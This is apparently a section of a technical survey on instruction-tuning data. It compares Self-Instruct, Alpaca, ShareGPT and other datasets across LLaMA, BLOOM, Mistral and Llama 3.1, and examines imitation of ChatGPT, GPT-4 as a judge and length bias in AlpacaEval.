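| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 82,439 | 42 | 29 |
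| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | 68,478 | 108 | 24 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 28 | 65 |
| Code-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 20,022 | 36 | 68 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4, answering Alpaca's requests | 52,002 | 28 | 162 |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 210,311 | 18 | 53 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and similar systems | 168,864 | 71 | 358 |

Wang and colleagues drew samples of 100,000 from CoT and Flan V2 to bring them closer to the others in size.

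### How Self-Instruct and Alpaca generated their data

Alpaca and its variants descend from a method that Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, tried out on GPT-3. (Yizhong Wang led both this project and the comparison of twelve datasets.) They wanted a base model to produce its own instruction data from a small number of human examples, and the procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one solved instance. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six of their own and two that it had generated earlier, and had it continue the list.
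2. GPT-3 labelled each new instruction as a classification task or not, after seeing 12 instructions that were and 19 that were not.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input and then an answer for each ordinary task. For classification tasks the order was reversed: it wrote the possible answers first and then an input to fit each. Without this change its inputs leaned towards one answer. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences.
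4. Software removed bad or repetitive results, such as answers that merely repeated the input, and instructions that mentioned images or graphs. Surviving instructions joined the pool from which the next round drew its examples.

The repetition filter used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The filter rejected any new instruction that scored 0.7 or more against an existing one. "Write a poem about the sea" has six words and "Write a short poem about the sea" has seven, and they share six in order. Their score, as usually computed, is 2 × 6 / (6 + 7), or 0.92, so the filter would reject the second. "Write a letter to the editor" shares only three words in order with the first and scores 0.5, so it would pass.

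This filter does not check whether an answer is correct. One of the researchers reviewed one instance of each of 200 instructions. The instruction described a valid task in 92 percent of cases, but the answer was acceptable in only 58 percent, and every part of the example was valid in 54 percent.

GPT-3 nevertheless followed instructions much better after training on this data. On 119 SuperNI tasks absent from training, its average ROUGE-L score against the reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An early version of InstructGPT scored 40.8. Training GPT-3 instead on 50,000 examples from P3, another collection of converted tasks, gave 37.9, and training it on SuperNI's own training tasks gave 49.5. The untuned GPT-3 often produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop, so part of its gain probably came from learning to give one answer and stop.

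*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from the same 175 tasks but generated its data with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. According to Stanford's documentation, the team simplified the process by writing a new prompt that spelled out the requirements, asking for 20 instructions at once, no longer treating classification tasks separately, and generating only one instance per instruction. Tuning LLaMA 7B on the resulting data took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors and cost less than 100 dollars.

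The source model's habits carried over to the model trained on its outputs. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and Taori and colleagues attributed this to the short answers of text-davinci-003, Alpaca's source model.

### Twelve datasets on one base model

Wang and colleagues put all the datasets into the same chat template and trained a separate copy of LLaMA 13B on each one for two epochs. They then tested the models on MMLU and HumanEval without examples in the prompt, TyDiQA with one example, BBH with three and GSM8K with eight. The BBH and GSM8K examples included worked reasoning. The HumanEval score estimates how often at least one of ten attempts at a program works.

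In the table, "mean of five" is the plain average of the five benchmarks shown. The published average also includes AlpacaEval, but Wang and colleagues did not test the untuned model on it.

| Tuning data for LLaMA 13B | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval | Mean of five | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | 33.6 | – |
| SuperNI | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 24.3 | 20.9 |
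| CoT | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 39.5 | 33.9 |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 35.1 | 29.8 |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 30.5 |
| OpenAssistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 32.6 | 36.9 |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 25.2 | 21.8 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 46.4 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 40.9 | 23.9 | 30.6 | 26.9 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 29.0 |
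| Code-Alpaca | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 32.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 32.5 | 37.6 |
| Baize | 43.7 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 33.6 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 29.4 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 42.0 |
| Human mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 40.1 | 39.2 |
| Human+GPT mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 42.9 | 45.2 |

Data that resembled a test tended to help with that test. Tuning on CoT raised the GSM8K score from 14.5 to 40.0, and tuning on Code-Alpaca raised the HumanEval score from 28.6 to 34.2. CoT, Google's reasoning collection, includes GSM8K's own training problems, so the CoT model had been trained on exactly this type of question. The GSM8K gain was much smaller, from 7.0 to 12.5, when the prompt asked for the answer without reasoning.

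Tuning on eight of the twelve datasets lowered the mean score on the five benchmarks, and tuning on Dolly raised it by only 0.3 points. ShareGPT has the highest published average of any single dataset because of its high AlpacaEval score, but CoT has the highest mean on the five benchmarks alone.

The human mixture combined Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and OpenAssistant. The Human+GPT mixture added GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT, and was also used to compare base models. It had the best average score, 45.2, though it came first on only two benchmarks, GSM8K and BBH. Mixing seems to have protected the model from the worst effects of each dataset. Training on ShareGPT alone cut the TyDiQA score to 30.5, but the mixture that includes ShareGPT scored 45.6.

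Small differences in the GSM8K column mean little because Wang and colleagues, to save time, used only 200 of the 1,319 test questions. A score of 14.5 percent is 29 correct answers, with a sampling error of about 2.5 percentage points. The gap between that score and Alpaca's 9.5 percent could be due to chance, but the gap between it and CoT's 40.0 percent (80 correct answers) is too large for that.

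### Why some datasets lowered scores

Wang and colleagues suggested that the losses on GSM8K and TyDiQA came from the style and quality of the data. Many of the datasets contain little or no worked reasoning and little text in languages other than English, so the model may have partly lost both abilities. They did not test this hypothesis, which they could have done by adding worked reasoning or other languages to a dataset that lacked them.

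SuperNI's results at a smaller size support the part about reasoning. Tuning on SuperNI cut LLaMA 7B's BBH score with worked reasoning from 33.0 to 3.3, but raised its score from 32.2 to 37.4 when the prompt asked for the answer alone. The tuned model could evidently still do many of the tasks but no longer did them in the format the test required. For the reasoning version of BBH, the scoring software takes the word after "So the answer is" as the answer, or the entire response if that phrase is missing. At 13B, however, SuperNI also cut the score without reasoning, from 37.1 to 9.4, so format may not be the whole explanation.

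SuperNI's short answers, which average 39 tokens, don't seem to be another cause. Flan V2's answers average only 31 tokens, yet training on it raised GSM8K to 20.0 and BBH to 40.8. Flan V2 contains a small amount of worked reasoning, which may have been enough to preserve the format.

The explanation for TyDiQA fits the data less well. OpenAssistant's data, which volunteers wrote in many languages, cut the score from 43.2 to 33.4, while Dolly, which is in English, raised it to 46.5. Prompt length fits the results better. SuperNI, CoT, Flan V2 and Dolly have the longest prompts of the twelve datasets, and they are the only four that raised the TyDiQA score. Long prompts often contain a passage to read, as does this version of TyDiQA.

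Long answers may have lowered the score further, because TyDiQA measures word overlap with a short reference answer. If the reference is two words and the model writes a correct ten-word sentence that contains both, recall is 1 but precision is 0.2, so F1, which combines them, is 0.33. Some of ShareGPT's apparent loss may therefore come from longer answers rather than poorer reading, though the scores alone can't separate the two.

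Training on Self-Instruct lowered LLaMA's scores on all five benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attributed this to poor data from a weak model, which agrees with the low share of valid answers in the earlier manual check. The same data had greatly improved GPT-3 on SuperNI's tasks, but GPT-3 was tested there without examples and gained from learning to answer at all. LLaMA's prompts for three of the five benchmarks already showed the expected format.

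### Size, answer length and source vary together

The experiment keeps the base model and training procedure fixed, but changing the dataset changes several things at once. ShareGPT has 11 times as many examples as Dolly, and its answers are about four times as long. Users wrote its requests and strong models wrote its answers. If the ShareGPT model does better on a benchmark, any of these differences could be responsible.

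The same problem affects the mixtures. The human mixture contains about 250,000 examples and the Human+GPT mixture about 490,000, so models trained on the larger mixture received about twice as much training as well as more varied data. Wang and colleagues did not train a model on a mixture cut to the size of a single dataset.

The Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca datasets come closest to a controlled pair because they contain the same requests. Replacing text-davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's raised MMLU by 1.9 points, GSM8K by 7.0, BBH by 2.2 and HumanEval by 6.7, but lowered TyDiQA by 7.6. GPT-4's answers were also 2.5 times as long, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better model writing the answers from the effect of longer answers.

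### Larger models gained less

With the Human+GPT mixture, most gains over the untuned model shrank as LLaMA grew:

| LLaMA model | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | +13.3 | +15.0 | +5.5 | +5.1 | +8.6 |
| 13B | +7.0 | +26.0 | +4.0 | +2.4 | +7.3 |
| 30B | +3.1 | +17.0 | +2.4 | −3.4 | +5.2 |
| 65B | +0.5 | +9.0 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +2.5 |

Wang and colleagues concluded that tuning does not help improve abilities that are already strong in the base model. On MMLU, even the half-point gain from tuning at 65B depended on the prompt. With five examples in the prompt, the untuned 65B model scored 63.3 and the tuned one 60.8.

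The rows differ in training settings as well as model size. For the 30B and 65B models, Wang and colleagues halved the learning rate and cut training texts at 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048, so these models may have learned less from the same data. But MMLU gains also shrank between the 7B and 13B models, which had identical settings. In Llama 2, the gain fell from 7.4 points at 7B to 0.3 at 13B.

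Unsuitable data, however, could cause larger losses in larger models. Training on ShareGPT lowered TyDiQA scores by 12.7 points at 13B, 20.7 at 30B and 25.2 at 65B. The 65B model started from a higher score, 56.8, which left more room for a drop.

### Prompt formats and mixtures of equal parts

For *The Flan Collection*, Longpre and colleagues tested how much the format of converted tasks matters. They tuned T5 models on prompts without examples, prompts with a few examples, and prompts with worked reasoning. Mixing these formats improved performance by 2 percent or more in every test setting, even when the test used only one format, such as prompts without examples.

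In these experiments, the balance between sources also mattered. If one source has a million examples and another has ten thousand, a random draw from the combined pool picks the smaller source only about once in a hundred times. Developers therefore limit how often the largest sources appear. The experiments used academic benchmarks, so they don't establish that the same choices would improve an assistant's free-form writing.

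Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Instruction Mixture for Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, removed one of the confounding factors in the comparison of twelve datasets. They took 20,000 examples each from Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and P3, and tuned Llama 2 at 7B and 13B on every combination. GPT-4 also graded the tuned models' answers to 1,180 requests. The HumanEval column gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, so its scores are lower than they would be if the models had ten attempts at each problem.

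| Tuning data | Academic average, 7B | Academic average, 13B | HumanEval, 7B | HumanEval, 13B | GPT-4's grade, 7B | GPT-4's grade, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 58.8 | 13.7 | 15.4 | – | – |
| Alpaca | 56.9 | 61.0 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 60.6 | 64.0 |
| Code-Alpaca | 56.2 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 17.9 | 57.4 | 62.4 |
| P3 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 45.8 | 47.8 |
| Alpaca + Code-Alpaca | 56.1 | 59.5 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 61.2 | 65.6 |
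| Alpaca + P3 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| Code-Alpaca + P3 | 57.9 | 61.9 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| All three | 57.1 | 61.0 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 59.6 | 61.4 |

Training on P3 alone reduced the 13B model's programming score almost to zero, much as SuperNI and Flan V2 had lowered LLaMA's. Dataset size cannot explain this loss, because the single datasets were all the same size. Adding Code-Alpaca, with only 20,000 code examples, more than reversed the loss, raising the score from 0.3 to 18.2.

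Adding converted tasks (P3) raised the academic average at both model sizes but lowered the grade GPT-4 gave the model in every mixture. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore advised developers to choose a mixture according to the model's intended use. They used 20,000 examples of each type, so the mixture of all three had 60,000. Any gains from mixing may therefore be due to the extra data, but this doesn't undermine the finding about grades, which fell even though adding P3 increased the amount of data.

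The ratio of specialised to general data had a less regular effect. As the team added specialised data to 20,000 general examples from Alpaca, Llama 2 7B's academic and programming scores first fell, then rose to a peak at 1.5 specialised examples for each general one. The team suspected that adding more than this led to overfitting.

On MMLU, smaller models again gained more. Tuning on P3 raised the 7B model's score from 40.8 to 46.0, but all seven combinations left the 13B model below its untuned score of 52.1.

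### Chinese datasets on BLOOM

Si, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese*, ran a similar experiment with twelve Chinese datasets. They used LoRA instead of full tuning, and a different base model, BLOOM, with about 7 billion parameters. One of their tests, Belle-eval, has 1,000 varied requests, and ChatGPT scored the responses against reference answers. The other, MMCU, has 11,845 multiple-choice questions in medicine, law, psychology and education.

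| Tuning data for BLOOM | Examples | Belle-eval | MMCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.2 | 4.0 |
| Belle (text-davinci-003) | 1.54 million | 59.2 | 17.8 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 (GPT-4) | 49,000 | 58.1 | 19.1 |
| ShareGPT-zh (shared conversations) | 158,000 | 53.6 | 10.5 |
| COIG-trans (over 2,000 translated tasks) | 66,000 | 45.7 | 16.1 |
| pCLUE (9 converted tasks) | 1.2 million | 40.0 | 21.9 |
| xP3/zh (16 converted tasks) | 1.07 million | 29.4 | 18.8 |

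The table leaves out six of the twelve datasets. Across all twelve, the five that came from OpenAI's models or shared conversations raised the Belle-eval score by 3 to 11 points, while six of the other seven lowered it. The exception, Firefly, contains half a million examples from Belle. Every dataset raised the MMCU score.

Si and colleagues explained the losses on Belle-eval by the narrow form of converted tasks, which a model can easily overfit. COIG-trans did better than the other conversions and had by far the most varied tasks. It also had far fewer examples than xP3/zh, so a lack of data cannot explain xP3/zh's low score. (The team used only a third of xP3's Chinese data.)

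Answer length is another possible explanation. BLOOMZ, which BLOOM's developers had tuned on converted tasks, scored 43.9 on Belle-eval, while the untuned BLOOM scored 48.2. Si and colleagues noted that BLOOMZ wrote shorter responses, which ChatGPT often marked down. Short answers helped on MMCU, where the software accepted only an exact match with the correct option, and BLOOMZ scored 30.4 to BLOOM's 4.0. BLOOM scored so low mostly because it failed to answer in the required form, so the gains on MMCU overstate how much the models learned about medicine or law.

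The losses on reading tasks also recurred. Alpaca-GPT4 raised BLOOM's score for brainstorming from 41.8 to 88.2 but lowered its score for extracting information from a text from 58.0 to 44.1. All five datasets from OpenAI's models or shared conversations lowered the extraction score. A plausible cause is lack of practice with supplied passages, which also fits the TyDiQA results. A shortage of data in the right language can't be the cause, because the tests and the tuning data were both in Chinese. Only 37 of Belle-eval's requests test extraction, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain.

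Si and colleagues then added translated chain-of-thought data to Alpaca-GPT4. The programming score rose from 53.7 to 60.8 and the mathematics score from 36.8 to 41.7, while the average across all ten kinds of request fell from 58.1 to 57.9. As with LLaMA, the added data helped mainly on tests that required worked reasoning.

### Newer datasets on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1

In *Infinity Instruct*, Li, Du and colleagues at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (2025) repeated the comparison with more recent open datasets, tuning Mistral 7B on OpenHermes, MAmmoTH2 and Bagel. MATH contains harder mathematics problems than GSM8K, MBPP tests basic programming, and C-Eval consists of exam questions in Chinese.

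| Tuning data for Mistral 7B | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 56.5 | 34.6 |
| OpenHermes | 73.0 | 18.2 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 61.7 | 43.0 |
| MAmmoTH2 | 50.0 | 17.6 | 27.4 | 33.0 | 57.9 | 40.4 |
| Bagel | 58.9 | 18.3 | 35.4 | 39.2 | 54.9 | 37.5 |

The 2023 pattern held only in part. The choice of dataset still made a large difference, and the best and worst GSM8K scores were 23 points apart. But tuning raised 16 of Mistral 7B's 18 scores, compared with 32 of 60 for LLaMA 13B. OpenHermes, a broad collection of synthetic examples, raised all six scores and came first on five, which no single dataset had done for LLaMA. Better data or a stronger base model could explain the difference. Li and colleagues did not tune Mistral 7B on Alpaca or SuperNI, so their results can't separate the two.

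A second set of tests used Llama 3.1 8B and six open datasets. Only MAGPIE-Pro, in which an already tuned model wrote both the requests and the answers, raised all six scores. OpenHermes raised GSM8K from 50.1 to 73.4 but lowered MATH from 13.4 to 9.9, although it had raised Mistral's MATH score. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large log of people's conversations with chatbots, cut GSM8K to 29.4. ShareGPT, which also contains real conversations, had raised LLaMA 13B's GSM8K score, so training on such data does not always affect mathematics in the same way.

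Li and colleagues reported the best overall result for their own dataset, with 56.5 against 52.1 for MAGPIE-Pro. The 56.5 is unreliable because its four mathematics and programming scores match, to the decimal, those they give elsewhere for Mistral 7B, which suggests a copying error. In a separate table, Llama 3.1 8B tuned on the same data averages 53.3. They also chose the programming examples for their resemblance to HumanEval's prompts, which gives their dataset an advantage on that test even though they removed close duplicates.

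In a 2025 experiment on mixing datasets, researchers tuned Mistral 7B on 3 million examples of mathematics, code and knowledge, on 300,000 chat examples, or on both. The large set alone gave 54.4 on the academic tests and 16.0 on a newer version of AlpacaEval, while the chat set alone gave 43.9 and 23.8. Shuffling the two together gave 50.9 and 22.3, and training on the large set first and the chat set afterwards gave 52.0 and 25.5. Adding chat data to the large set still lowered academic accuracy somewhat, but the drop was smaller when the model trained on the chat data last.

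## Training on ChatGPT's answers and the gap between raters and benchmarks

Imitation data attracted developers in 2023 because models trained on it seemed almost as good as ChatGPT and cost very little to make. The 13B version of Vicuna, the LLaMA model tuned on ShareGPT conversations, cost around 300 dollars to train. LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), made the best-known claim about such models, putting Vicuna's quality at more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's.

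### How LMSYS arrived at 90 percent

The LMSYS team tested Vicuna on 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as role play, programming and rough numerical estimates. GPT-4 wrote the questions and judged the answers. For each question, the team put Vicuna's answer and another model's answer into one prompt and asked GPT-4 to score both out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, then added up the scores.

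| Model compared with Vicuna | Its total score | Vicuna's total score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, untuned | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca 13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna's 638 points are 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on 45 percent of the questions.

Even a poor answer earns points, so the ratio of two models' scores doesn't measure their relative quality. Untuned LLaMA, which often fails to follow instructions, averaged 6.4 out of 10 and reached 74 percent of Vicuna's total. Multiplying that by Vicuna's ratio to ChatGPT would give LLaMA 68 percent of ChatGPT's quality. The score GPT-4 gave an answer also depended on the other answer in the prompt. On the same 80 questions, Vicuna scored a total of 704 when compared with Alpaca and 638 when compared with ChatGPT.

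LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging programming and mathematics. The figure spread anyway, and many in the technology industry came to believe that open models would soon catch up.

Wang and colleagues later tested ChatGPT on the same benchmarks as their own models. One of those models, LLaMA 13B tuned on a reproduction of the ShareGPT data, is closely related to Vicuna.

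| Test | LLaMA 13B tuned on ShareGPT | ChatGPT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 70.5 | 83.6 | 84% |
| MMLU | 49.3 | 67.9 | 73% |
| BBH | 40.4 | 66.1 | 61% |
| TyDiQA | 30.5 | 51.9 | 59% |
| HumanEval | 34.1 | 88.4 | 39% |
| GSM8K | 27.0 | 76.0 | 36% |

The tuned model came closest to ChatGPT on AlpacaEval, the only one of the six tests that GPT-4 judges. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that ChatGPT may have seen some of the benchmark questions during training, so part of its lead on the other five tests could be artificial.

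### The Berkeley experiment

In May 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how much of ChatGPT's ability other models gain by imitating it. Most of them had released their own imitation model, Koala, a month earlier. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), they compared two kinds of imitation data.

The broad dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, was meant to cover everything people ask ChatGPT. It contained about 50,000 English conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The requests were varied, with an average BLEU similarity of 8 percent between each request and its closest match in the dataset, compared with 61 percent in a SuperNI sample of about the same size.

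The targeted dataset covered one task, answering the short factual questions in the Natural Questions benchmark. The researchers took ten questions and answers from the benchmark's validation set, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and had it write 6,000 similar questions, each with an answer of a few words.

The researchers fine-tuned three base models: LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, released in 2019. They used between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of broad data. About 70 crowd workers then compared the tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

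The crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The ratings soon stopped improving as the researchers added data, but kept improving with larger base models.

The broad data brought little or no improvement on benchmarks. The conference version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) added results for GSM8K and for summaries of news articles. For the summaries, the targeted data consisted of ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 Reddit posts. The summary score, ROUGE-1, measures how many single words a summary shares with a reference summary.

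| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

Training the 13B model on a broad set of ChatGPT's answers lowered its accuracy on Natural Questions from 20% to 15%. Training it instead on 6,000 examples targeted at that benchmark raised its accuracy from 20% to 27%, closing almost two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT.

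These changes do not necessarily mean that the models lost or gained knowledge. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference exactly. A model trained to write conversational replies is more likely to answer "It was Alexander Fleming", which scores zero if the reference is "Alexander Fleming". The prompt asked for one or two words, but the model may not have followed this instruction. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the losses to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The gain from the targeted data is unlikely to come mainly from new facts, since 6,000 short answers can cover few of the facts in the test. Those examples probably trained the model to recall facts it had already learned and give them in the expected form.

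Summarisation was an exception to the general result, with broad imitation closing 37 percent of the 7B model's gap to ChatGPT and 27 percent of the 13B model's. A model writing a summary selects and phrases facts from the article, so a better writing style may help more than it does in answering questions from memory. The conference version still states that broad imitation improved none of the benchmarks, which its own summary scores contradict. Its overall conclusion is milder than that of the 2023 version, whose abstract called model imitation "a false promise". The 2024 abstract says that imitation is useful for teaching models to follow instructions and to avoid toxic output.

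Larger base models did better in both the benchmarks and the ratings. The Berkeley team therefore recommended that developers of open models work on better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. The evidence for this advice is weaker than the evidence about imitation data, because the team used size as a stand-in for quality and their smallest model, GPT-2, was also much older than LLaMA.

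### What the imitation models copied

To explain the high ratings, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the 13B model's answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. They also had ChatGPT answer the same requests a second time. The similarity between ChatGPT's two answers is a practical ceiling for the 13B model, because ChatGPT's answers to the same request vary.

| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | 20 million tokens | 80 million | 150 million | ChatGPT's second answer |
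|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The model picked up most of ChatGPT's style from the first 20 million tokens. Its tone had changed completely by then, but its use of lists kept increasing and almost reached the ceiling at 150 million tokens. By imitating ChatGPT, the model also learned to decline questionable requests.

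### Why the crowd workers missed errors

The paper illustrates the problem with two answers, one from ChatGPT and one from the imitation model, to a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Both answers opened with an overview, listed differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's included the false claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when its standard form has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues judged the imitation model's whole answer inaccurate, but a reader would need to know the subject to notice.

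The researchers selected crowd workers who had high approval ratings on earlier tasks and lived in an English-speaking country, and paid them about 15 dollars an hour. The workers were not specialists, and checking a single technical claim can take longer than reading both answers. A worker who cannot check the claims has to judge the answers by their fluency, structure and confidence, which the imitation models had learned to reproduce.

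The choice of prompts probably also helped the imitation models. The researchers removed programming questions, on which the models were far behind ChatGPT, because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. In a sample of ShareGPT requests that the team sorted by hand, 31 percent asked for free writing and 16 percent were general questions. If the 255 test prompts were similar, many had no factual answer to get wrong, and the workers may have been right to rate the imitation models and ChatGPT about equally on those.

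Gudibande and colleagues did not have experts check the rated answers for errors. They based their explanation on examples like the one above and on the contrast between ratings on one set of prompts and accuracy on another. Their account of how raters can miss such errors is convincing, but they did not estimate how often this happened.

### GPT-4 as a judge

Expert raters are expensive, so most developers used GPT-4 as the judge instead. When Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley gave GPT-4 the same prompts, its ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', with a somewhat stronger preference for ChatGPT. The agreement could mean that GPT-4 is a good substitute for human raters or, as they pointed out, that it shares the crowd workers' bias toward style.

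Wang and colleagues found evidence of such a weakness in the AlpacaEval win rates of their tuned LLaMA models against text-davinci-003.

| Tuning data | Mean answer in the data (tokens) | Win rate, 7B | Win rate, 13B | Win rate, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 358 | 62.4 | 70.5 | 73.6 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 162 | 57.3 | 63.1 | – |
| OpenAssistant | 213 | 51.4 | 58.1 | – |
| Alpaca | 65 | 21.4 | 21.9 | – |
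| Baize | 53 | 20.0 | 21.9 | – |
| Code-Alpaca | 68 | 15.3 | 15.8 | – |
| Dolly | 91 | 11.0 | 13.7 | – |
| Unnatural Instructions | 24 | 7.5 | 8.4 | – |
| CoT | 53 | 5.0 | 6.0 | – |
| Self-Instruct | 29 | 4.0 | 5.0 | – |
| SuperNI | 39 | 2.9 | 4.2 | – |
| Flan V2 | 31 | 3.1 | 3.2 | – |
| Human mixture | – | 28.7 | 35.0 | 43.4 |
| Human+GPT mixture | – | 48.6 | 56.5 | 61.8 |

The three datasets whose answers average more than 150 tokens produced win rates above 50 percent, and no other single dataset got past 22 percent. For the 13B models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the win rate and the average number of different tokens in a model's answers. The lengths of the training answers in the table also correlate with the 13B win rates of the twelve single datasets, at 0.91.

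The correlation does not prove that GPT-4 rewards length for its own sake, because long answers may contain more useful information and the datasets with long answers mostly came from strong models. Wang and colleagues doubted that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens. Still, the win rates clearly missed abilities that other tests measured. The CoT model had the best benchmark average of any single-dataset model but won only 6 percent of its comparisons. The 13B ShareGPT model had a higher win rate than the 65B model tuned on the Human+GPT mixture, although the 65B model scored far higher on all five benchmarks.

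The researchers then had 18 people, all staff at the Allen Institute for AI or students at the University of Washington, judge answers to 332 requests. The raters chose the more helpful of two answers and decided whether each was acceptable on its own. An acceptable answer had to fulfil the request, contain no significant errors and not repeat itself.

AlpacaEval and human raters could rank models in opposite orders. On AlpacaEval, the 7B model tuned on the Human+GPT mixture had a win rate of 48.6 percent, compared with 43.4 percent for the 65B model tuned on the human mixture, but human raters found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often. This is probably because the larger model gave plainer answers with fewer serious faults. The comparison is imperfect because the two evaluations used different judges and requests, as well as asking a different question about the answers.

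### Correcting AlpacaEval for length

AlpacaEval's developers tried to remove the effect of length with a statistical correction. By 2024 they had made the test harder by comparing each model with GPT-4 Turbo instead of text-davinci-003, and GPT-4 Turbo also served as the judge. Scores from this version can't be compared with the 2023 win rates above.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that a developer could easily manipulate the ordinary win rate. When told to answer with as much detail as possible, GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3 percent of comparisons with its own normal answers. When told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, it won 22.9 percent.

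Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. They fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice between model m and the baseline b on request x:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left( (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x \right)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The θ terms stand for the general quality of the two models. The lengths of the two answers are $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, s is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's assessment of this model. The last term adjusts for requests that are unusually hard or easy. Because tanh levels off, lengthening an already long answer has little further effect. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average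 the resulting probabilities over all 805 requests.

Suppose a model's quality term is −0.8, φ is 1, and all its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the two terms sum to −0.04 if we ignore the difficulty of the requests. The uncorrected win rate is 49 percent, so the model appears about equal to the baseline. Without the length term, the win rate is 31 percent.

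The table gives the ordinary win rate first in each pair and the length-controlled one second.

| Model | Asked to be concise | Normal prompt | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
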